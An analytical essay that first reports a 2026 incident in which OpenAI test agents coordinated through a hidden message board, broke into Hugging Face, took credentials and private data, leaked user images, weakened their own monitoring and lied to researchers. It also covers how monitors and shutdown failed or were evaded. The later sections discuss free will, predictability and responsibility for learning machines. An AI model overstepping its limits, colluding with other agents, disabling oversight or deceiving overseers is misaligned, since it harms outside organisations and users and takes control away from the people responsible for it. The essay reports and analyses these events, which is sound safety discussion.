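The setting can change an agent's behaviour by more than most testers allow for. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Testing had made the model look far worse than it would be for customers. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, testing would make it look better than it was. A hundredfold error is as large as the difference between the two rows of the table, so a company could learn less from $1.2 million of runs in the wrong setting than from $12,000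 of runs in the right one.

Test results also go out of date when the developer changes the model. OpenAI reported that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of their environment, while a newer one often kept trying, including by looking for ways around those limits. Thousands of trouble-free runs with an earlier model would have been little help in predicting this.

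### What happened in July

On 8 July, OpenAI started ExploitGym tests that launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR estimates that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the grader worked. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

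The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials for its systems, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The agents gained nothing in the test, because most of them already had the correct flag, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted it.

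The dates that OpenAI published show how many chances it had to intervene:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but the staff on call advise that the test doesn't have to stop |
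| 4–6 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI repairs the system without grasping what the messages mean |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes testing, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems leads it to stop the tests |
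| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the same report that OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on some of them. Hugging Face announced its incident three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its agents.

The message board also makes the test-run calculation unreliable, because the calculation assumes that each run is independent. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others read the board and refused to take part. Testing 300 agents one at a time could have shown how often an agent misbehaves on its own, but not what would happen once agents could recruit each other.

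METR's account has limits too. Its investigators studied little outside the week from 7 to 13 July, lacked records of a small part of the activity, and had so much to read that they relied on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says that it noted in the text anything else it left out that was important to the conclusions.

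### Beyond control, or not controlled in time?

Most of the evidence suggests that OpenAI could have controlled these agents with reasonable effort but didn't. The company already had monitors that check a model's chain of thought (the working notes it writes before acting) for signs of misconduct. It used them on many other projects but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

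That estimate is probably somewhat generous. OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they were looking for behaviour the company already knew about. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who received one let the test continue.

OpenAI hasn't published what the monitoring would have cost, but its prices allow a rough estimate. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, costs $2 per million tokens of input, according to InfoCity. Having Sol read a million-token run once would add about 5% to the $40 that Astra's output costs. The true figure would be higher, because a monitor is only useful if it reads during the run, and people have to investigate its false alarms. Even at several times that price, monitoring would cost much less than a break-in at another company.

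Stopping the agents was fairly easy once OpenAI decided to do it. Responders began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, and by 29 July they had shut down every version of the main model they had identified. The delay still mattered, as Wiener warned it would when operators are slow, because agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's research computers during those hours. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It wants shutdown to become automatic eventually.

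Later events make it less certain that control will stay practical. While OpenAI was strengthening its defences in September, it had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed those flaws, and says it found no route that agents could trivially use while evading its monitors. But on 22 October METR and Redwood reported several further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

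Monitoring is also less useful if agents can weaken it. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases that came to light in October. In these cases, agents doing routine coding work reduced the monitoring of their own activity or of a program they were moving. One agent then denied it.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one. The incident alone doesn't establish that, but the concern is reasonable. The agents were conspicuous and left tens of thousands of messages behind, so the effort needed to control them is a poor guide to the effort needed to control agents that hide their activity.

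### The price of regaining control

OpenAI responded to the incident by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. This kind of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also rebuilt the affected systems and moved staff to security and safety work. The company described the cost and the delays to its research as significant but gave no figure.

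Finding out what had happened was expensive too. Three investigators from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, enough for 10,000 of the $40 test runs above. OpenAI's own review of its models' past activity covers roughly 50 petabytes of data and could take months, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). By early October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it still considered Hugging Face the most serious case.

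In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models' internet access cut off.

OpenAI also dropped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. According to the report, during internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

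Withholding a model from the public very reliably prevents it from harming customers, but the developer loses everything it could have earned from the release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later, which limited the loss in this case. OpenAI added monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests. The release suggests that the company considered these safeguards adequate, but it isn't independent evidence that they are.

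The pauses and the cancelled release are hard to reconcile with the idea that these machines were already beyond their developer's control. OpenAI stopped training, kept a model off the market and then resumed training on its own terms. These steps were much more disruptive than running existing monitors on one more set of tests would have been.

### Developers, users, outsiders and governments

OpenAI has options that few other observers have. It holds the weights and the logs, can run as many copies as it can afford, and can switch the machines off. A business that rents an agent can't replay it exactly or inspect its weights. For many jobs, though, it is enough to test the agent on the business's own tasks, limit what it can open or spend, and check its work.

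Ordinary users have much less control over what a developer's agents do with their data. Agents in OpenAI's research environment took 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on outside image-hosting sites, where anyone with the direct link could see them. According to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, OpenAI couldn't tell the owners because it had removed the details that connected the images to accounts. Individual users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but if they later rate a conversation, it can still be used.

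Outsiders never agreed to deal with the agents. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that agents linked to OpenAI had made unauthorised test edits, which readers never saw, and had tried and failed to break into a public note-taking tool. The agents also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May. According to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026), Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's head of product and technology, said that OpenAI admits its agents behave unpredictably but must also accept responsibility for preventing and monitoring the risks.

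An organisation in Wikimedia's position can strengthen its defences, block traffic and replace stolen passwords, as Hugging Face did. It can't predict the agents, and it can't stop them at the source without the developer's help. If these measures cost more than the damage they prevent, the agents are effectively uncontrollable for that organisation, even though the developer could stop them within a few hours.

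Governments were among the outsiders. Sözcü reports that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to Australia's national health data portal in June, and to websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Department of Commerce. Unlike a private victim, a government can require a developer to monitor its agents or hand over its records, but it still needs people who can interpret those records. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine which training led to an agent's misconduct and whether the planned fixes would work, and it accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

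A government can also change how much of the damage the developer pays for. Suppose that monitoring a set of tests costs $1 million and would prevent a break-in that otherwise has a 10% chance of happening. The break-in would cost the developer $4 million and other organisations $20 million. Monitoring would save the developer only $400,000 on average, so a developer that considers only its own losses won't pay for it. The average saving for the developer and the other organisations combined is $2.4 million. If the law made the developer pay for all the damage, the developer would save the full $2.4 million, which is $1.4 million more than monitoring costs.

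## Whether a machine that is costly to predict is free

An AI agent that Wikimedia lacks the resources to predict or stop is effectively free of Wikimedia's control, but few people would conclude that the agent has free will. Compatibilists think free will can exist in a deterministic world, and incompatibilists think it can't. Neither side has traditionally said much about how much computation a prediction takes. Several scientists have argued that the debate should consider this, because it may explain why beings that follow fixed laws seem free.

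### Apparent freedom

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram argues that people seem free of laws, even though all the parts of their brains presumably obey them, because the brain as a whole is probably computationally irreducible. If so, there is no more direct way to work out its decisions than to follow its activity. He compares the brain to a cellular automaton whose behaviour is so complicated that an onlooker might say it "just decides to do this or that". The automaton gives this impression without outside input or any source of randomness.

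Wolfram adds that, in practice, we call a system free mainly because we can't readily predict it. The mathematician Rudy Rucker sums up the view in a blog post (Rucker (2004), *Free Will*) by saying that a mind's computation is "both deterministic and unpredictable".

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord partly accepts this view in his chapter of Zenil (2013), *Irreducibility and Computational Equivalence*, a collection of essays on Wolfram's book. He imagines that Alice knows every rule governing Bob, a Turing machine that alternates between thinking for four steps and perceiving one symbol. If Alice still can't predict Bob, Bringsjord agrees that she will rationally believe Bob has free will. But a rational belief can still be false, and in his view a decision is free only if it is up to the person who makes it. If the laws of nature and events long before an officer's birth guarantee that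 he will raise his hand to start a battle, giving that signal isn't up to him.

Irreducibility doesn't weaken this argument. It lengthens the calculation from those early events to the officer's hand, but the hand still has to go up. Irreducibility therefore doesn't help an incompatibilist, and a compatibilist who never saw determinism as a threat has no need for it.

Bringsjord goes too far when he says Wolfram never even hints that our decisions are in fact free. Elsewhere in the book, Wolfram writes that people can "in a meaningful way show free will". Bringsjord also concedes too much when he compares Bob to the small Turing machines of the busy beaver problem to argue that Alice can't predict Bob. Those machines are hard to predict because it is hard to tell whether they will ever halt. If Alice knows what Bob will perceive, she can find his state at any given step by applying his rules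 that many times. And failing to predict something doesn't normally lead people to credit it with a will. For example, hardly anyone thinks Rule 30 chooses its centre column, even though nobody knows a shortcut for computing it.

### Machines that believe they are free

Lloyd asks a narrower question, which is whether a decider will believe that it is free. His "Turing test" for free will has four yes-or-no questions, which the decider puts to itself. He discusses a thermostat and the operating system of a phone or computer, and on his account their honest answers would be:

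| Question | Thermostat | Operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Am I a decider? | yes | yes |
| Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate? | yes | yes |
| Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders? | no | yes |
| Can I predict my own decisions beforehand? | no | no |

A thermostat has only two internal states, which is too few to simulate anything. An operating system with enough memory can simulate any computer, and it already has to account for its own needs when it allocates memory and processor time. The fourth question is a check on honesty, because according to Lloyd, anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. But his theorems rule out only foreseeing every decision, so a person with regular habits could truthfully answer yes about a particular decision, such as what to eat for lunch tomorrow.

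A decider passes by answering yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth. Lloyd concludes that such a decider is likely to believe it has free will, though the belief may be false. Passing doesn't require consciousness. He accepts that somebody could wire a very simple machine to give the right answers, but this doesn't worry him because the test is for the decider's own benefit. He says compatibilists can take his results as justifying a central feature of free will, and incompatibilists can take them as explaining the illusion of free will.

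Lloyd's test concerns what a decider can predict about itself, whereas the test based on how much computation a prediction takes concerns other observers. Lloyd points out that a woman may not know what she will decide even if a neuroscientist reading her brain signals already does. A machine could therefore pass his test even if its owner could predict it with very little computation.

The computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum doubt that unpredictability produces the feeling of freedom. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (Blum and Blum, 2022) describes a robot whose brain is a "Conscious Turing Machine". The machine has many processors working in parallel, and at every clock tick each one enters a small piece of information in a competition. The winning piece goes into a tiny short-term memory, which broadcasts it to all the processors. The Blums define these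 broadcasts as the machine's conscious thoughts.

Suppose the robot is playing chess. One processor's message that several moves are possible wins the competition. Other processors then propose moves and work out the consequences until the robot settles on the move it rates best. This computation takes time, during which the robot's processors have the information that it has options and can compare them. Blum and Blum define the feeling of free will as this conscious deliberation and the exercise of free will as the act of choosing, both of which are possible in a deterministic world.

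They define free will as the ability to violate physics, which nothing has. Yet they say that the robot can "rightly" believe it has free will. By their definition that belief is false, and the robot can rightly believe only that it is choosing.

Their objection to Lloyd is more convincing. They argue that the feeling of freedom comes from recognising that there are choices to weigh. Someone multiplying 97 by 89 doesn't know the answer until she works it out, but she doesn't feel free to make it anything other than 8,633. A diner who is almost sure she will order the soup can still feel free to have the salad.

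### Unpredictable even in principle

Aaronson thinks unpredictability matters to freedom, but he sets a much higher standard than the test of how much computation a prediction takes. A system has what he calls Knightian freedom if even his ideal observer, with any technology that physics allows, couldn't give reliable probabilities for its behaviour. (The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty without them.) A radioactive atom doesn't qualify, because physicists know the probability that it will decay in the next hour. A digital program doesn't qualify either, because an observer can copy it. Connecting the program to an ordinary random-number generator doesn't help, since the observer can still calculate the probabilities. A program that takes more computation than anyone alive can carry out is effectively free of everyone but has no Knightian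 freedom.

Aaronson suspects that Knightian freedom is necessary for free will, but says it isn't sufficient. He considers it an open scientific question whether human brains have it. He cares about the answer partly because a perfect predictor of a person would be hard to tell apart from a second copy of that person. If such copies were possible, someone could travel to Mars by transmitting a scan of her brain, but she would have to decide what should happen to the original on Earth. He grants that these puzzles are not evidence that copying is impossible.

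One objection is that the weather is unpredictable too, and nobody thinks it is free. Aaronson replies that the weather is unpredictable only in the way dice are. A supercomputer using the best measurements physics allows might give a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain date next year. An extra butterfly might change whether the storm happens but would hardly change the 23%, because the calculation already averages over millions of other small disturbances. In a brain, by contrast, a change in a few molecules might make a critical neuron fire, and so change the probability of a decision that affects the rest of someone's life.

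Aaronson finds another objection more serious. Suppose a deterministic AI converses as well as a person and uses the movements of a gerbil in a box to break ties between equally good options. If the gerbil's brain has Knightian freedom, then so does the combined system, until somebody unplugs the box. The gerbil would give the AI freedom like a magic charm. Aaronson answers that the AI runs the same program with or without the gerbil, so the gerbil is part of its surroundings. But in a human brain, it may be impossible to remove the source of unpredictability without changing how the person thinks.

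He admits that this isn't conclusive, because the details that matter for thought may be far larger than those that quantum physics prevents anyone from copying. Even if he is right about the brain, his reply explains only why nobody could copy a person, not why noise inseparable from someone's thinking would make a decision more truly hers.

Hossenfelder (2012), in *The Free Will Function*, reports a survey at a physics conference in which 17 of 40 people thought a perfect predictor of their choices was possible, and 18 of 38 thought one would undermine free will. For free will, she requires at minimum that an agent can do something nobody else could have predicted. She rejects a version in which others can't predict the action in practice, because it is too vague about who is predicting, when, how precisely and by what method. She asks whether, on that version, the planets had free will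 before Kepler found the laws of their motion.

The cost test resolves most of these questions by requiring people to specify the observer, the accuracy and the deadline in advance. By the same test, Mars before Kepler was effectively free relative to an astronomer who needed its position more accurately than the methods of the time allowed. That is true, but only as a description of the astronomer's difficulty in predicting Mars, and it doesn't show that the planet had a will.

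Hossenfelder therefore requires that an action be unpredictable in principle. She also requires that it not be random and not follow inevitably from anything available earlier. To show that this is possible, she imagines an agent making a series of choices, each among ten options numbered 0 to 9. A "free will function" picks each option by reading the digits of a number such as π backwards from a very distant decimal place. If the agent started from the ninth decimal place, its choices would be 3, 5, 6, 2, 9, 5, 1, 4 and 1. Someone who recorded the choices and knew they came from π still couldn't tell what came next without knowing where the agent had started. The choices aren't random, because the function determines each one.

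An ordinary computer could run such a program, but then anyone with the code could predict it. Hossenfelder avoids this by making the function a law of nature that doesn't follow from anything else. She says the example is arbitrary and isn't meant to describe reality, but it shows that determined, non-random and unpredictable behaviour is logically possible. It is less clear that the agent chooses anything. If a woman settled every question by looking up the next digit in a secret book, we would hesitate to say she was making up her own mind.

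### Control, reasons and alternatives

Neither Aaronson nor Hossenfelder requires the agent to have reasons for what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of free will centers on the abilities to consider reasons and control one's own actions. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he argued that the kinds of free will worth wanting include these abilities, and that determinism doesn't take them away.

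Building on Dennett's work, List (2025) says in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a system has free will if we have good explanatory reasons to regard it as an agent that has intentions, can choose between alternatives and controls the resulting actions. On this view, we shouldn't ask whether the system is unpredictable or its algorithms indeterministic. In the earliest version of the paper, from late 2024, List used a stricter standard, asking whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to see the system this way.

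List argued in earlier work that a deterministic system can have alternatives at the level at which we describe people. The description "She is hungry and reading the menu" fits an enormous number of arrangements of particles, some of which lead to her ordering soup and others to her ordering salad. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing List on the podcast Mindscape, said that he had no freedom to choose his guest at the level of particles, but did at the level of human agents.

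An incompatibilist will reply that the diner's particles are in only one of those arrangements, so just one meal is really possible. List's alternatives come from coarse-graining, which leaves out the details that determine the outcome. A tossed coin has such alternatives too, because "the coin is in the air" fits some arrangements that lead to heads and others that lead to tails. List must therefore rely mainly on the conditions about intention and control to distinguish people from coins.

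Some machines may already meet all three conditions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes a study by the philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela, who examined two agents based on language models and concluded that they do. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by two philosophers in Tehran, replies that List's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. It argues that they amount to "functional autonomy", whereas strong free will requires an ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of values. According to the paper, this ability depends on consciousness and on emotions such as resentment, which current AI systems lack. The claim that it depends on consciousness and emotion is the most disputable, because a machine might be able to revise its goals without feeling anything.

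The cost test and the philosophers' criteria give different results even in everyday cases:

| Case | Effectively free, under the cost test? | Knightian freedom? | Free will, on List's conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next month's hailstorm, for a farmer | yes | no | no |
| A coin in the air, for someone who must call it and can't touch it | yes | no | no |
| A woman who takes the same walk at seven every morning because she has tried the others and likes it best | no, for a newcomer who wants company | unknown | yes |

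The storm and the coin pass the test because they are hard to predict, although neither has any aims. The woman fails it because the newcomer can learn her routine by looking out of the window for a few days. But she considered the alternatives and acts on her own judgement, so it would be odd to call her less free than the coin. Self-government can even make people predictable, as when someone reliably keeps promises.

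The test has another weakness. If a neighbour already knows a woman's routine, a further forecast is worth nothing to him, so the test counts her as effectively free of him for the purposes of prediction, even though he is the person who can predict her best.

Those who think freedom requires unpredictability can reply that the woman's walk isn't the kind of decision that matters. Aaronson imagines a machine that correctly predicts what people will have for dinner, which films they will watch and which socks they will wear, but regularly fails to predict their most important decisions. He suspects that it would shake most people's sense of freedom only slightly. He also mentions the philosopher Robert Kane's suggestion that we exercise freedom mainly in the few decisions that shape our character. People may feel this way, but that doesn't make unpredictability essential to freedom, since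 a doctor's refusal of a bribe is no less her own if her friends correctly predict it.

### An owner who doesn't bother

Control threatens freedom more than prediction does. Suppose a museum leaves an AI agent running on an old server, where it answers visitors' letters. An administrator could rewrite the agent's instructions in a minute, but nobody at the museum cares what the agent writes. If the museum has nothing at stake, the agent is effectively free of it under the cost test, just as Turing's wheel is free of people who don't care where it stops.

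Political philosophers have long disagreed about human cases of this kind. Isaiah Berlin, in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, described negative liberty as the area within which a person can act without interference from others. Philip Pettit objected in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any time. Pettit instead defined freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere with a person arbitrarily.

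The museum's agent is free on Berlin's account for as long as nobody interferes with it, but on Pettit's account it isn't free at all. Both were writing about people, and a program with no interests of its own loses nothing by having a master. The cost test's simple verdict resembles Berlin's, because it depends on whether the museum has any reason to act. The break-even stake is closer to Pettit's view. If a minute of the administrator's time costs $1, the agent keeps its independence only while the museum has less than a dollar at stake in its letters. An agent that would take $10 million to bring under control is much less at its owner's mercy.

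The break-even stake still leaves out whether the person with the power has to answer for using it, which Pettit considers essential. An owner who can shut a machine down on a whim dominates it in Pettit's sense, while a judge who can order the same shutdown under published rules, subject to appeal, does not. The cost test would treat the two alike if their shutdowns cost the same.

According to Blum and Blum, a robot stops being autonomous if an outside operator controls its decisions so that it can't do otherwise. The operator could do this through a built-in override, a special processor that wins every competition for short-term memory and freezes the robot whenever it attempts something forbidden, as happens to Robby the Robot in the film *Forbidden Planet*. Threatening the robot with pain or death doesn't remove its autonomy, because the robot still decides how to respond. The robot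 would apparently remain autonomous if the operator could use the override but never did, which makes the Blums' view closer to Berlin's than to Pettit's.

Pettit's slave deliberates, has reasons and controls many of his actions, so he meets List's conditions for free will. But he lacks political freedom, which depends on his relation to someone else. Being "effectively free of an observer" is also a relation, so it resembles political freedom more than free will.

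### Who answers for a learning machine

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that it is unfair to hold makers responsible for what their machines do if they can't predict it. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator learns from the manual what to expect and so takes over control from the maker. For example, a person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets fire to a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

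Machines that learn while in use don't fit this scheme. Matthias gives the example of an office lift that adapts to the flow of passengers and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the failure, because the lift has changed its own program since it left the factory. Even a perfectly made lift will sometimes go wrong, because it has to learn by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be responsible, and that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

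Control often doesn't require prediction, though this argument treats unpredictable behaviour as behaviour that the maker can't control. The manufacturer could add a timer that overrides the learning program and sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias also imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and injures a child. Its maker could have limited the dog's speed without foreseeing the galloping. A maker who leaves out a simple safeguard like this can fairly be blamed for the result. Similarly, OpenAI didn't have to predict that its agents would attack Hugging Face in order to run its existing monitors on their tests.

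Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that the manufacturer might be to blame for selling the lifts without warning of the dangers, but calls that "a different point". He also rejects an appeal to statistics, because even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, a given one might still make a mistake. But people can be responsible for a risk without knowing how it will turn out. We blame a drunk driver for driving even though he can't predict whether he will hit anyone.

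The remaining gap is the harm that a learning machine does after its makers and operators have taken every reasonable precaution. Nobody may deserve blame for that harm, but the same can be true of ordinary accidents. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of his own, and says that society shares the loss in such cases through taxes and insurance. The law can also require someone to pay without finding fault. In many countries, the keeper of a tiger must compensate the people it injures, however careful the keeper was.

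The philosopher David Gunkel divides responses to the problem into three groups. "Instrumentalism 2.0" still treats machines as tools, so people are responsible for everything the machines do. "Machine ethics" would give some machines responsibilities of their own, and "hybrid responsibility" would spread responsibility across networks of people and machines. The danger of spreading it too thinly is that a company, its supplier and its customer may each do nothing because each is only slightly responsible.

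Holding the machine itself responsible requires a criterion for which machines can be responsible, and difficulty of prediction is a poor one. Wolfram suggests that we hold young children, animals and the insane less responsible because their brains perform less sophisticated computations, so their behavior is less free of their surroundings and underlying rules. This is hard to reconcile with his own Principle of Computational Equivalence, which implies that a child's brain should be as sophisticated as an adult's because it is not "obviously simple". The same reasoning applies to many cellular automata, which nobody holds responsible for their behavior. A more natural explanation is that young children understand less about the consequences of their actions and have less control over their impulses.

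Matthias now puts more emphasis on the people and companies behind the machines. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule".

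## Attempts to define agency by computation

How hard a machine is to predict is a poor guide to whether it is responsible for what it does, but other facts about its computation might be a better guide. Some writers use computation to define when an action comes from an agent, and others use it to define which things are agents.

### The cook and the safe

The physicists Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, accept Bringsjord's objection that irreducibility explains only why a will seems free. They look for a computational account of one part of actual freedom, which philosophers call sourcehood. An action meets this condition if it comes from the agent, not merely from the laws of nature and the state of the world before she acted.

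Their example is a cook, John Smith, who can make thousands of different breakfasts. On some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. On others he thinks of his travels in Vietnam and makes pho. The example assumes that physics is deterministic. One evening, a machine scans John and his apartment perfectly. Researchers load the scan into a computer, lock the computer in a safe and let it simulate the night and the morning. When they open the safe, they find that the computer has correctly predicted John's breakfast. They tell him that his memories that morning made no difference, because the prediction depended only on the state of his apartment the night before.

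A fast computer would reproduce John's decision before breakfast and a slow one after it. Krumm and Müller argue that this difference can't affect whether he is free, because both computers reproduce the decision, apparently without the feelings that he regards as its source. They conclude that efficiency is irrelevant to the problem of free agency. If so, testing how much computation a prediction takes measures something other than free agency. A program that runs for one second may be the source of its outputs even if anyone can predict them by running a copy for a fraction of a cent.

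For Krumm and Müller, the important question is whether the computer had to contain counterparts of John's thoughts. If it could have found the answer by an unrelated method, John has reason to worry. But if every successful method must include something that thinks about his late wife, the researchers are wrong, because his feelings also helped produce the prediction inside the safe. Krumm and Müller identify John with the working structure of his thoughts, not with the matter in his brain. On this view, the safe contained a second representation of John, so he was the source of both the prediction and the breakfast.

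Under one proposed definition, a process has computational sourcehood if, typically, nothing can reproduce its outputs without containing a step-by-step image of the process. Irreducibility rules out only methods that are much faster than the process, while sourcehood also rules out slower ones that work differently. For example, adding up 89 copies of 97 gives the same result as multiplying 97 by 89 with the school method, but it takes longer and goes through different intermediate results. The school method would therefore lack sourcehood even if it were the fastest possible.

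### A conjecture about universal machines

Krumm and Müller formalize the idea by treating John as a Turing machine T, the state of his apartment the night before as its input *x*, and the computer in the safe as a universal machine U, which receives *x* and a description of T. They conjecture that, for a large class of machines T, every universal machine reproduces T's successive states in some form on most inputs.

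In the first version of their paper, from 2021, Krumm and Müller made the claim for "most" machines and allowed that the exceptions might differ between universal machines. The later version requires a single class that works for all universal machines. This requirement is strict because a programmer can give a universal machine a special method for any program that has one. The class must therefore exclude every program, such as school multiplication, whose results can be computed in a substantially different way.

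The universal machines in textbooks behave as the conjecture says. One that Frederick Hennie described in 1977 divides its tape into a small work area, a list of T's rules and a copy of T's tape. It copies T's current state and symbol into the work area, searches the list for the matching rule, updates the copy of T's tape and starts again. At the end of each cycle, anyone who knows the code can read off exactly what T would look like at that point. In symbols,

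C_T(*x*, *t*) = φ(C_U(*x*, τ(*t*))).

The left side is T's complete state after *t* steps, C_U is the complete state of U (which also holds T's description), τ(*t*) is the time at which U finishes simulating step *t*, and φ is the rule for reading T's state from U's.

Some universal machines can reproduce the result of a machine T without imitating it. For example, Krumm and Müller describe a machine that computes an enormous prime number, then halts without using it or producing any output. A universal machine could recognise this program and halt at once. Adding useless internal states to the program gives infinitely many exceptions, so the conjecture covers only a large class of machines.

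The harder problem is deciding which reading rules φ are acceptable. If φ may only copy, a machine can simulate only machines that behave exactly like itself. If φ may be any computable function, even a clock that ignores its input and makes one mark on its tape at every step can simulate every machine. To simulate a machine T, φ counts the marks, runs T for that many steps and reports the result. The clock formally counts as a simulation of T even though φ does all of T's computation.

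Limiting the running time of the rule φ doesn't help, because φ needs enough time to read the clock's tape, and while it reads *t* marks it can run T for *t* steps.

Requiring φ to be simple also excludes machines that ought to count. Krumm and Müller sketch a universal machine that imitates T step by step but keeps nearly all of T's work tape encrypted. Each stored digit is the real one if a key digit is 0 and the opposite if it is 1, and each key digit takes exponentially long to compute. The machine decrypts a cell when it needs it and encrypts it again afterwards. To read T's whole state, φ has to compute the keys for all the other cells, which is anything but simple. (The argument is informal and relies on three assumptions, one of which is that φ doesn't run T itself.)

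Their last proposal is that φ should preserve structure. If two states of T are close, the states of U that represent them should be too. Hennie's machine meets this condition, because changing one digit on T's tape changes only a few digits on U's. The encrypting machine seems to meet it as well, since flipping a real digit flips one stored digit.

The clock fails because it has too few states close to the original. Suppose T turns a ten-digit binary input into a million digits of output. Flipping each output digit in turn gives a million states very close to the original. But the clock's state consists only of the input and the number of marks. By Krumm and Müller's count, fewer than 524,288 clock states are within three small changes of the original, so some of the million neighbours have no clock state nearby. If T is universal, the mismatch grows faster than any computable function as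 the inputs get longer.

Krumm and Müller haven't defined "close", and they doubt that counting changed digits is the right measure. The conjecture therefore has no exact statement or proof yet.

Even a proof would establish little about free will. Rule 30 might turn out to be the source of its centre column, but nobody would call it a free agent. Krumm and Müller largely agree, since they set aside deliberation, praise and blame to study one component of free will. An incompatibilist can also reply that John's feelings could be indispensable and still be determined by the state of his apartment the night before.

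It isn't clear that freedom requires computational sourcehood either. For years, Lloyd's wife predicted what he would order for lunch by a method that had little in common with his long deliberation over the menu, yet the choice was still his. Krumm and Müller could answer that their conjecture is about reproducing everything a machine outputs, on most inputs, whereas she predicted one habit. But then sourcehood belongs to John's detailed behaviour as a whole, and he might lack it for the single choice of an omelette.

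### Does autonomy imply undecidability?

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims to have proved something much stronger, that every truly autonomous system is unpredictable and that this is part of what autonomy is. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it meets three conditions:

1. It has internal states that don't depend only on its present input.
2. Its own internal logic helps to determine its actions, so outside stimuli don't fully fix them.
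3. It can read from its environment and write to it.

According to Azadi's central theorem, every autonomous agent and its environment have some possible property for which no program can correctly predict, from every starting state, whether they will ever reach a state with that property.

A vending machine is a counterexample because it meets all three conditions. It stores a count of the coins it has received, it may drop a can after the second coin but not the first, and it takes in coins and gives out cans. If the machine is in a closed, deterministic world with a finite number of possible states, the whole system must eventually repeat itself, so anyone can answer every question of this form by running the system until a state recurs.

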